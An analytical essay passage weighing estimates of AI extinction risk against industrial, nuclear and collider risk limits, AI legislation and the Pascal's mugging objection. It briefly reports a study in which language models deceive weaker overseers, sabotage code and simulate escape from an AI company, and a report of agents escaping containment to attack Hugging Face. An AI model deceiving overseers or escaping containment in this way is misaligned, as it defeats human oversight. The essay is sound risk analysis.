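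The slope of the line is also a choice. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a 1980 proposal by the commission's advisers to weight large accidents slightly more than proportionally, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. If HSE's line had that slope, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 35 trillion a year. Dutch guidance for chemical sites uses a power of 2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. With that slope, HSE's limit would be about 1 in 10^20 a year. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that official criteria vary especially widely. Extending them from 50 deaths to 8 billion magnifies every difference.

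The natural risk from asteroids also fails the proportional test. It is about one in a million per century, which, converted to a yearly figure, is 8,000 times the extended limit. Under that limit, AI could count as intolerable even if its risk were far smaller than the asteroid risk humanity has always lived with, which would be strange. A defender of the limit could reply that HSE intends its criterion mainly for hazards that people have some choice about accepting, and that people can choose whether to build more powerful AI but have no choice about being exposed to asteroids.

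ONR's draft avoids some of this guesswork because it has a separate indicator for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with no upper limit on deaths. For a whole nuclear site, inspectors treat a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable and do not press for improvements below 1 in 10 million. Taken literally and converted to yearly averages, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about five times the upper level, and their figure for 2030 is slightly above the lower one. But these levels are for radiation from one site, so the comparison shows only that a nuclear inspector would not ignore an industrial accident with those odds.

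### What regulators require in the tolerable region

The superforecasters' 0.38% lies between HSE's two boundaries for individual risk, where a risk is neither negligible nor forbidden. The organisation that creates such a risk has to assess it properly, review it from time to time and reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it in return for a benefit, provided that someone is controlling it, though people may still object to it.

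British law treats a precaution as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An extinction risk of 4.9 in 100,000 a year amounts to about 3,400 expected deaths a year among Britain's 69 million people. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so if British law treated extinction from AI as it treats a chemical explosion, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth for one year would be worth about £340 million to Britain alone. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, nuclear companies near the upper boundary must in practice spend up to ten times the benefit, which would be £3.4 billion here, while those near the lower boundary need spend no more than the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for major hazard sites, adds that judgments of gross disproportion should take into account the possibility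 of many people dying at once.

The legal test may soon become less demanding. In a Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the law, and the taskforce wanted a simple proportionality test instead. The UK government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and intended to settle the changes by the end of 2026. A weaker test would reduce what an organisation has to spend, but a 0.38% risk would still fall outside the broadly acceptable region.

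HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. It advises against most housing developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. The superforecasters' figure for AI is about five times that level. Whether the stricter standard suits AI depends partly on how much people would lose by not building it. Those who expect AI to cure diseases will think that loss much greater than the loss of a housing estate.

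Even when the yearly risk of death is below one in a million, the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions remains, although HSE doesn't usually demand more. A company whose product had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing each person would still have to fit a cheap safety device, whereas someone who treated the risk as zero would spend nothing on it. HSE's lower level therefore doesn't support ignoring Thorstad's or Fodor's estimate completely.

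HSE also sometimes acts on risks below this level because the public cares about them. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year between 1994 and 1999, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although such deaths were rare.

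HSE's principle is to rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper boundary, such as the AI experts' 3%, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Such bans are uncommon. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical so hard to contain that HSE had no confidence in any way of controlling exposure. Someone who accepted the 3% and wanted to continue developing AI would have to argue that further safety work could reduce the risk, or that AI deserves an exception.

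### Do these limits suit subjective probabilities?

HSE based its figure for gas on a count of deaths, but the AI figures are judgments because there are no human extinctions to count. ONR says its framework is based on actual industrial information and that only realistic or best estimates can be compared with it directly. A critic could reasonably say that a forecaster's 0.38% should not be listed in the same table as an accident rate.

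Many regulated risks were never measured either, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Nobody could fly an aircraft for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to check that a failure is rare enough. Regulators usually estimate the cancer risk from a trace of a chemical by extrapolating from animals that received far larger doses. Reactors had produced electricity for about two decades before the first full calculation of their accident risks appeared in 1975. Still, these estimates rest on more evidence than the AI forecasts do. Engineers can estimate how often a whole system will fail by testing valves and sensors and combining their failure rates, but AI forecasters have no comparable tested parts to start from.

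HSE allows for expert judgment when nobody can test the competing models of a hazard. Confidence in that judgment then depends on how the organisers chose the experts and dealt with bias. Doubts about how the 2022 tournament recruited and kept its AI experts could justify lowering their 3% estimate. But the superforecasters' much lower figure would have to be 49 times too high for the risk to be at HSE's broadly acceptable level. If that figure were only about two times too low, the risk would exceed the limit for the public.

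Even if the critic is right that no forecast of extinction is good enough for these tests, HSE wouldn't treat the risk as negligible. As the likelihood of a harm becomes more uncertain, HSE gives more weight to the consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes that the harm will happen and plans for it. It used this kind of reasoning for genetically modified organisms, whose dangers were hard to estimate. ONR likewise lets its inspectors leave a very low risk alone only if the estimate of that risk is credible, and an estimate of one in a billion wouldn't be credible if all the forecasts are guesswork.

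HSE's precaution applies only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, either because the hazard resembles one already known to be dangerous or because a sound theory explains how the harm would come about. People worried about AI offer both kinds of reason. They point to the many large mammals that died out when humans arrived, and to theories of how AI could come to pursue goals that its makers did not intend. Sceptics reply that software is not a rival species and that the theories don't explain how AI would do the difficult part, which is killing everyone. If the sceptics are right, HSE would have no reason to take special precautions against extinction. But they would have to make that case with arguments about how AI behaves, because the lack of accident statistics doesn't settle the question.

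## What chance of extinction has anyone proposed to accept from a new technology?

Regulators set risk limits for factories and reactors with a view to accidents that most of humanity would survive. On a few occasions, scientists have had to ask what chance of killing everyone would be acceptable. The earliest known case arose during work on the atomic bomb.

### Compton and the burning atmosphere

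In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and two others later reached the same conclusion in a fuller analysis.

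The famous number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and calculation showed it was slightly less. Later writers have changed the figure. Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

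It is doubtful that anyone calculated a probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that the wartime analysis contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had instead blamed Buck, saying that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Just after the war he had sounded a little less certain, telling a Senate committee, according to Time, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

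Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the human race. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that he thought three in a million was about the highest real risk he could accept. Even if Compton invented the estimate, he may have meant the limit seriously. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so the limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, at a time when the alternative seemed to be a German bomb. But Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk.

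### The particle collider

In 1999 some people worried that the RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, could destroy the Earth. Its collisions between gold nuclei might conceivably create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

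Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, Busza and colleagues derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten-year run. The bounds ranged from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae, because strangelets from natural collisions should also destroy stars, and got a main bound of 1 in 50 million. These figures are the largest risks compatible with the evidence, and the true risk is zero if current physics is right.

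Both groups at first presented their bounds as reassuring enough without the theory, but Kent disagreed. With a world population of 6 billion, a 1 in 50 million chance of extinction gives 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance gives 60,000. He thought nobody would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is no better, on the usual assumption that a community should be at least as averse to a gamble as to the certainty of its average result. Expected deaths are a standard measure in risk analysis, though the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

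The physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that period, which is 50 million ten-year runs, their bound would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues at first said a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent objected, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

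Kent proposed a level himself, based on British policy for radioactive waste. For accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, the policy required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year. Kent took five deaths as typical and tightened the limit in proportion to the number of people at risk, which gave about 1 in 10^15 a year for killing everyone. The policy's general upper limit was ten times looser, so he could have defended 1 in 10^14. But he thought an acceptable risk should be well below 1 in 10^15, and counting future generations made that figure 10 million times stricter, or 1 in 10^22. Applying the same proportional rule to HSE's less strict limit for large industrial accidents gives about 1 in 10^12 a year.

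Kent also considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which people involved in collider policy had discussed. It allows an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which he put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He did not find this persuasive, because a company that killed an extra 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally.

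### Russell's limit for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk from AI, using asteroids and nuclear power as comparisons. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the risk of extinction from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

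The same month, he told Whitworth (2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*) that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. At a conference in Munich, he compared one in 100 million with the one-in-ten risk that some chief executives acknowledge, and said we were off by a factor of 10 million (Koch, *Germansplaining*). But this compares an annual limit with a risk over a longer, unstated period. Spread over a decade, a one-in-ten risk is about a million times his limit, and over a century it is about 100,000 times.

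His nuclear figures also vary. In Munich he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year. Both versions are stricter than the American standard for damage to a reactor's core, which Engels and colleagues give as 1 in 10,000 a year. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one in every 4,000. People have therefore put up with a much higher risk of meltdowns than Russell supposes. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because extinction is so much worse than any meltdown that the limit on its risk should be far lower. But his choice of one in 100 million rests mostly on the asteroids.

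By Kent's reasoning, Russell's limit is too high. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction each year means 80 expected deaths a year. Someone could defend the limit by saying AI offers people far more than a physics experiment does. Kent accepted that benefits can justify a risk, but insisted they can't make it negligible.

It is also unclear whether Russell's limit should apply to each model or to all models combined, since small risks from many models add up. American rocket regulators faced a similar choice. They had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit that humanity could accept for AI would have to cover every developer's models, and someone would have to divide it among them.

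### A number without a limit, and thresholds without a number

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that advanced AI escapes human control. dev.ua reports that he puts the chance of an existential threat from such AI at 90%, which is 300,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. However, losing control would not necessarily cause extinction, and Tegmark's proposal does not set a maximum acceptable probability.

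Engels and colleagues illustrate part of such a calculation. They had language models play games in which one model tried to deceive another that was supposed to catch it, and used the results to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed. For overseers 400 points behind on a rating scale borrowed from chess, where such a gap means losing about ten games in eleven, the success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% when the overseer had to spot sabotaged code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. This means the overseer failed between 48% and 91% of the time. The games are too far from real conditions for these figures to serve as a Compton constant. As the researchers point out, a model that can play the part of an escaping AI may not be able to escape, and the games leave out everything that would have to happen between an escape and human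 extinction.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the most careful discussion of limits for AI, gives no figure for an acceptable chance of extinction. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which sets how much harm is acceptable and with what probability, from a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Under a capability threshold, for example, a developer might require extra security for any model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Testing whether a model can do this is much easier than estimating how many people it will kill.

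A company that sets capability thresholds without considering probability may allow a far greater risk from one ability than from another. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would raise the risk above that level, and rely mainly on tests of those abilities when deciding whether to release a model. They warn against letting risk estimates determine the decision until the estimates are more reliable. They also warn that if companies are allowed to take competitors' future models as given, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

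They say regulators could choose the acceptable level by looking at risks people already take, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying other industries would give little guidance, because limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, and AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry.

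### Which estimates would pass?

The table divides each estimate by each of three of the proposed limits, and a result below 1 means the estimate is within that limit. Compton's limit was for a single project, so the table compares it with the full probability. The other two limits are annual, so for those the table converts the estimates to yearly averages.

| Estimate for AI | Compton, as Buck reported (3 in a million in total) | Russell (1 in 100 million a year) | Kent (1 in 10^15 a year) |
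|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2100: 3% | 10,000 | 39,000 | 390 billion |
| Superforecasters, by 2100: 0.38% | 1,300 | 4,900 | 49 billion |
| Superforecasters, by 2030: 0.0001% | 0.3 | 13 | 130 million |
| Fodor, by 2120: 0.0005% | 1.7 | 5 | 50 million |
| Thorstad, by 2070 ("doom"): 0.00002% | 0.07 | 0.4 | 4 million |
| Seven tournament participants, by 2100: zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle estimates are more than a thousand times higher than every limit. Thorstad's estimate is within Russell's limit of one in 100 million but would exceed the stricter limit of one in a billion at the other end of Russell's range. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is within Compton's limit only in Buck's version, because it is three times the one in three million that Horgan gives.

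An estimate for 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 1.3 million to meet Russell's looser limit. At most about a dozen of the 117 superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an estimate that low, and only the estimates of zero are certain to meet Kent's limit.

### What the law requires

None of the three main laws and codes for advanced AI specifies an acceptable probability. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Large developers must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify such risks, but they choose them themselves. As *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes,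 the law also includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, though reporting can't help after an incident that causes extinction.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither version specifies what probability would be unreasonable.

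The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Signatories must define levels of risk, mainly by what their models can do, justify the level they consider acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds it. They may also use probabilities, but the code doesn't specify an acceptable one. The AI Act itself requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't give a figure either.

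Legislators put numbers on deaths, damage and the amount of computing used to train a model, but they didn't set a maximum acceptable chance of extinction against which 0.38% could be judged. Under the California law, a developer that believed its next model had a 0.38% chance of killing everyone, or a 10% chance, could still release it unless its own framework ruled that out. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

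### How could a developer show that it complies?

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody knows how to show that an AI system meets it. Koessler and colleagues list the reasons: there are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't know much about why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates. Regulators could make that harder by having a different assessor estimate the risk at each step towards a disaster, so that no single assessor controls the final number.

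Russell's limit, like the one for aircraft failures, is too low to check by testing, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million years without a disaster. A developer would have to rely on a theoretical argument, which might be wrong. In an earlier paper on the collider, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wrote that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. A safety argument with a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake can't by itself establish a risk as low as one in 100 million, unless the mistake would probably be harmless.

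It is hard to show that even a well-understood system such as the collider meets Russell's limit, which would allow a total risk of 1 in 10 million over ten years. Dar and colleagues' main bound of 1 in 50 million meets the limit, but Busza and colleagues' most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, is a hundred times too high. Physicists could rely on theories that experiments had confirmed many times, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of what a highly capable model will do.

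Russell replies that the developer should carry the burden of proof. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports a talk in which he described the companies' position as being that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments may not impose one. This is a critic's summary, and the companies might put it differently. He answered that the argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations or for medicines". He compared the companies to an airline industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The breeders can't promise that the birds won't eat anyone, because they don't know how the birds work, and most people would see that as a reason not to let them fly.

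If the developer carries the burden of proof, regulators don't need a reliable estimate of the risk. They only need to check whether the developer has shown that the risk is low enough, and if it hasn't, it may not proceed. The limit could therefore amount to a ban on advanced AI until someone understands these systems. Russell accepts this possibility, and says that training enormous models whose workings nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI. People who expect AI to save many lives will think such a ban sacrifices too much. They could reasonably ask for a looser limit, or for the approach of Koessler and colleagues, in which a risk estimate is one consideration among several.

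A developer also couldn't satisfy Russell's rule simply by citing a low forecast, such as Thorstad's estimate of below one in 100 million a year. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can't get a new engine approved by quoting someone who doubts that it will fail.

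## Is the argument from AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

An argument resembles Pascal's mugging when the outcome it describes is so unlikely that only enormous stakes could make up for the low probability. Critics who call the argument from AI risk a Pascal's mugging are comparing it to a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2007.

### The mugger's offer

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill a vast number of simulated people if he isn't paid. He is almost certainly lying, but he names so many victims that even a minute chance of his telling the truth seems to outweigh five dollars. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, but he was worried about how to design an AI that would refuse. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a program that strictly multiplied every payoff by its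 probability would hand over the money, and Yudkowsky couldn't say what rule should stop it.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep his promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much. Pascal refuses again, because he finds it much harder to believe that the mugger would pay 20,000 livres than 100.

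The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to deliver whatever he promises at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which comes to 100 days when multiplied by Pascal's probability. Subtracting the day he gives up, Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

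The mugger could not exploit Pascal as long as Pascal's belief in the promised reward fell faster than the reward grew. Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give the same probability to every promise, however large. If he had put the chance of receiving N happy days at no more than 1 in N, no offer would have been worth more to him than his wallet.

Yudkowsky's version shows why that defence is hard to justify. A standard way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence is to give lower ones to hypotheses that take longer to describe. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and the mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 adds one symbol and multiplies the number of deaths threatened by 282 billion.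 If the extra symbol made the threat a thousand times less likely, the expected deaths would still rise 282 million times. The mugger can keep adding arrows, and the number of deaths threatened will always grow faster than the probability of the threat falls.

A victim could justify refusing the mugger by treating any hypothesis that involves so many people, or so much computation, as correspondingly improbable. Yudkowsky considered such a penalty but wondered whether it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than a universe. One of his readers suggested a simpler reason to refuse, which was that refusing to pay might be as likely to save those people as to kill them, so the two chances cancel. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, which is enough to favour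 paying when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's older argument for believing in God. In *The Wager*, Pascal weighs the finite pleasures of a worldly life against an infinitely happy life after death. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the size of the probability makes no difference. If the case for reducing AI risk worked like this, it would be as strong at a probability of 1 in 10^50 as at 0.38%.

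The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. A god who rewards atheists and punishes believers also offers an infinite payoff, so belief and disbelief both have infinite expected value, which gives no reason to choose either. A mugger who deals in finite amounts avoids this problem, because a finite payoff that is slightly more probable than its opposite has a higher expected value. Bostrom's mugger assures Pascal, who has begun to have doubts about infinity, that his powers are "strictly finite".

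Critics of the argument from AI risk use "Pascal's wager" and "Pascal's mugging" almost interchangeably, but the mugging is the better comparison because the number of lives at stake is finite. The size of the probability therefore matters.

### Who has made the charge?

The journalist Dylan Matthews called the argument from AI risk a Pascal's mugging in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, August 2015), which he wrote after attending a conference of effective altruists. People there told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because there could be 10^52 people in the future. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". His example was a wizard who says that humanity is about to die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. By this reasoning, you should pay even if the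 chance that he is right is 0.00000000000000001%. Matthews called this "a huge problem" for anyone who puts extinction risk above every other cause. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), which sympathises with Matthews, reproduces the central passage of his article.

In a passage that Matthews quoted, Bostrom gave his estimate of 10^52 future lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He then calculated that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His figures give 10^30. An error of ten orders of magnitude made no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust arguments with stakes this large.

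Matthews's account of the conference seems to have been fair. In a comment on Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), another attendee confirmed hearing the same argument there. Carey replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Matthews used as his example, had rejected such reasoning years earlier. But he accepted that if the argument annoyed even people at that conference, its supporters should probably stop using it.

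The term soon spread to much weaker cases. A month after Matthews's article, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) complained about a "bastardized version" in which people called any argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) is closer to the original. In it, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He relies on research about humanity's long-term potential and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic powers. Balfour considers this mugging "more insidious" than Bostrom's because the facts behind it are plausible.

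People still made the charge in 2026, sometimes as little more than a label. The technology site Techdirt files its articles under joke department names, and it listed Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) as "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept". The label fits the article badly, because Moody describes three incidents in which AI agents escaped the software meant to contain them, including one in which about 700 agents worked together to attack the website Hugging Face. These incidents don't establish the probability of extinction, but they are evidence that people can investigate, whereas Pascal had only the mugger's word and appearance to go on.

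Benthall comes closer to Matthews's objection. He observes that the loss could include every human life from extinction until the sun burns out, and remarks, "That's a lot of exposure!" He acknowledges that this is the largest loss someone might have in mind. Hubinger's estimate, which was in the news that week, was a 10% chance that everyone alive would die within a decade.

Other recent critics object to the forecasts themselves. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination. Calling such odds absurdly high accuses Alexander of a bad forecast, which is a different charge from Pascal's mugging, because the mugger's victim can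 estimate the odds sensibly and still hand over his wallet.

### Future lives and present lives

Supporters of work on AI risk make two arguments that critics often treat as one. The first depends on the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives, and the second on the people alive now.

Matthews's criticism seriously weakens the first argument. When supporters multiply a tiny probability by 10^52 lives, they rely on a number that nobody can check and that they can raise whenever the probability falls, much as the mugger does. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, and people lived for 80 years, about 100 trillion (10^14) people would be born. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 is 10^38 times larger because it assumes that humans settle other solar systems and run simulated minds on computers. Someone whose argument works only if they replace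 10^14 with 10^52 is behaving like the mugger.

A high risk of extinction also makes a vast future less likely. If the risk were 10% in every century, humanity could expect to survive nine more centuries on average. At the present population and lifespan, that would be about 90 billion future lives, a tiny fraction of 10^52. Supporters can reply that the danger may be temporary, and that humanity could be safe for a very long time if it survives this century. That might be true, but it is a further assumption, and the first argument is no stronger than the evidence for it. The higher someone's estimate of the risk, the more they need this assumption to expect an enormous future.

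The argument from present lives doesn't depend on a theory about the value of future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers, who recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they could expect to save over eight million lives, or 0.1% of the world's present population. He also wonders whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no big effort to reduce it.

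Gowers's figure of eight million does require a large reduction in risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of it. If the mathematicians removed only a thousandth of that 0.38%, they could expect to save about 30,000 lives.

Some people care about their descendants without giving much weight to the distant future. Carey points out that if each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as ours, together they would matter more than everyone now alive. If the generations are equal in size, including them multiplies the total stakes by 2.2. That is too little to make up for a minute probability, so moderate concern for future people doesn't turn a reasonable argument into a mugging.

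### The reply from the size of the estimates

The usual reply is that the published probabilities of extinction are too large for the argument to be a Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's story, Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38 trillion times that, and Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for AI "doom" is 2 billion times that. If Pascal had thought there was a 0.38% chance of being paid, an offer of 264 happy days would have made the trade favourable. Such an offer might still be a bad bet, but considering it would not be paradoxical.

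Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) describes a mistake people make when they hear about a large payoff. They notice that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, then assume that it is tiny and stop thinking about it. But the size of a payoff is not evidence of how likely it is. Yudkowsky's main example was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thought it had a substantial chance of working. Readers who think it has almost no chance can still accept his reasoning, because they disagree with him only about cryonics.

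He identified a second flaw in Pascal's wager, that an equally unlikely god might do the reverse. AI, too, might prevent extinction rather than cause it, perhaps by helping to stop a pandemic. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so a safe AI that removed every other danger could in principle prevent more expected deaths than an unsafe one would cause. That is a reason to compare the risks with and without AI carefully, as a patient compares the risks of having and not having an operation, but it doesn't mean that they cancel out.

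Matthews doubted that human-level AI is possible and that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people. Carey replied that someone who is unsure about such questions should give probabilities close to 50%, which are nowhere near 1 in 10^15. He was right that ordinary doubt doesn't produce astronomically small numbers, though it can produce fairly small ones. If extinction required four independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability would be about 6%. If it required twenty, its probability would be about one in a million.

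Alexander (2015), the blogger whom Pinker criticises, made a similar point in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. Matthews had written that he couldn't tell whether a $1,000 donation would reduce the risk by 10^-17 or by a far smaller number, which Alexander counted as 10^-66. To show how small that is, Alexander imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. On the same day, the researcher wins the lottery for the second week running and an election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10^-65, ten times Matthews's figure. His estimates are rough and partly a joke, but he was right that people often write down such numbers when they only mean "very unlikely".

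People also routinely guard against chances much smaller than 0.38% without thinking of it as a Pascal's mugging. They fasten their seat belts even for short drives. They insure their homes against fire, although only about 1 in 400 American homes has a fire each year. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, or on one four-hour flight in 100,000, but pilots practise for an engine failure in simulators and decide before take-off what they would do.

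Someone who calls the argument a Pascal's mugging could answer that these precautions are cheap and that the risks recur. Small risks add up over the tens of thousands of trips a driver makes in a lifetime, or the many flights an airline operates, whereas human extinction can happen only once.

Asteroids are a better comparison because they too could kill everyone. The chance of that is about one in a million per century, but astronomers still search for them, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether the impact would change its course. Hardly anyone thinks this work is irrational. The asteroid estimate does rest on craters and telescope surveys, while the AI estimates rest on judgment. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the AI estimates as numbers that people "just make up". But accepting that objection means treating the probability as unknown, not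 as tiny.

### Counting only people alive today

A simple test of whether an argument is a Pascal's mugging is to leave out everyone not yet born. The table multiplies several probabilities of extinction by the 8 billion people alive today and, separately, by the 100 trillion who would be born if humanity lasted another million years.

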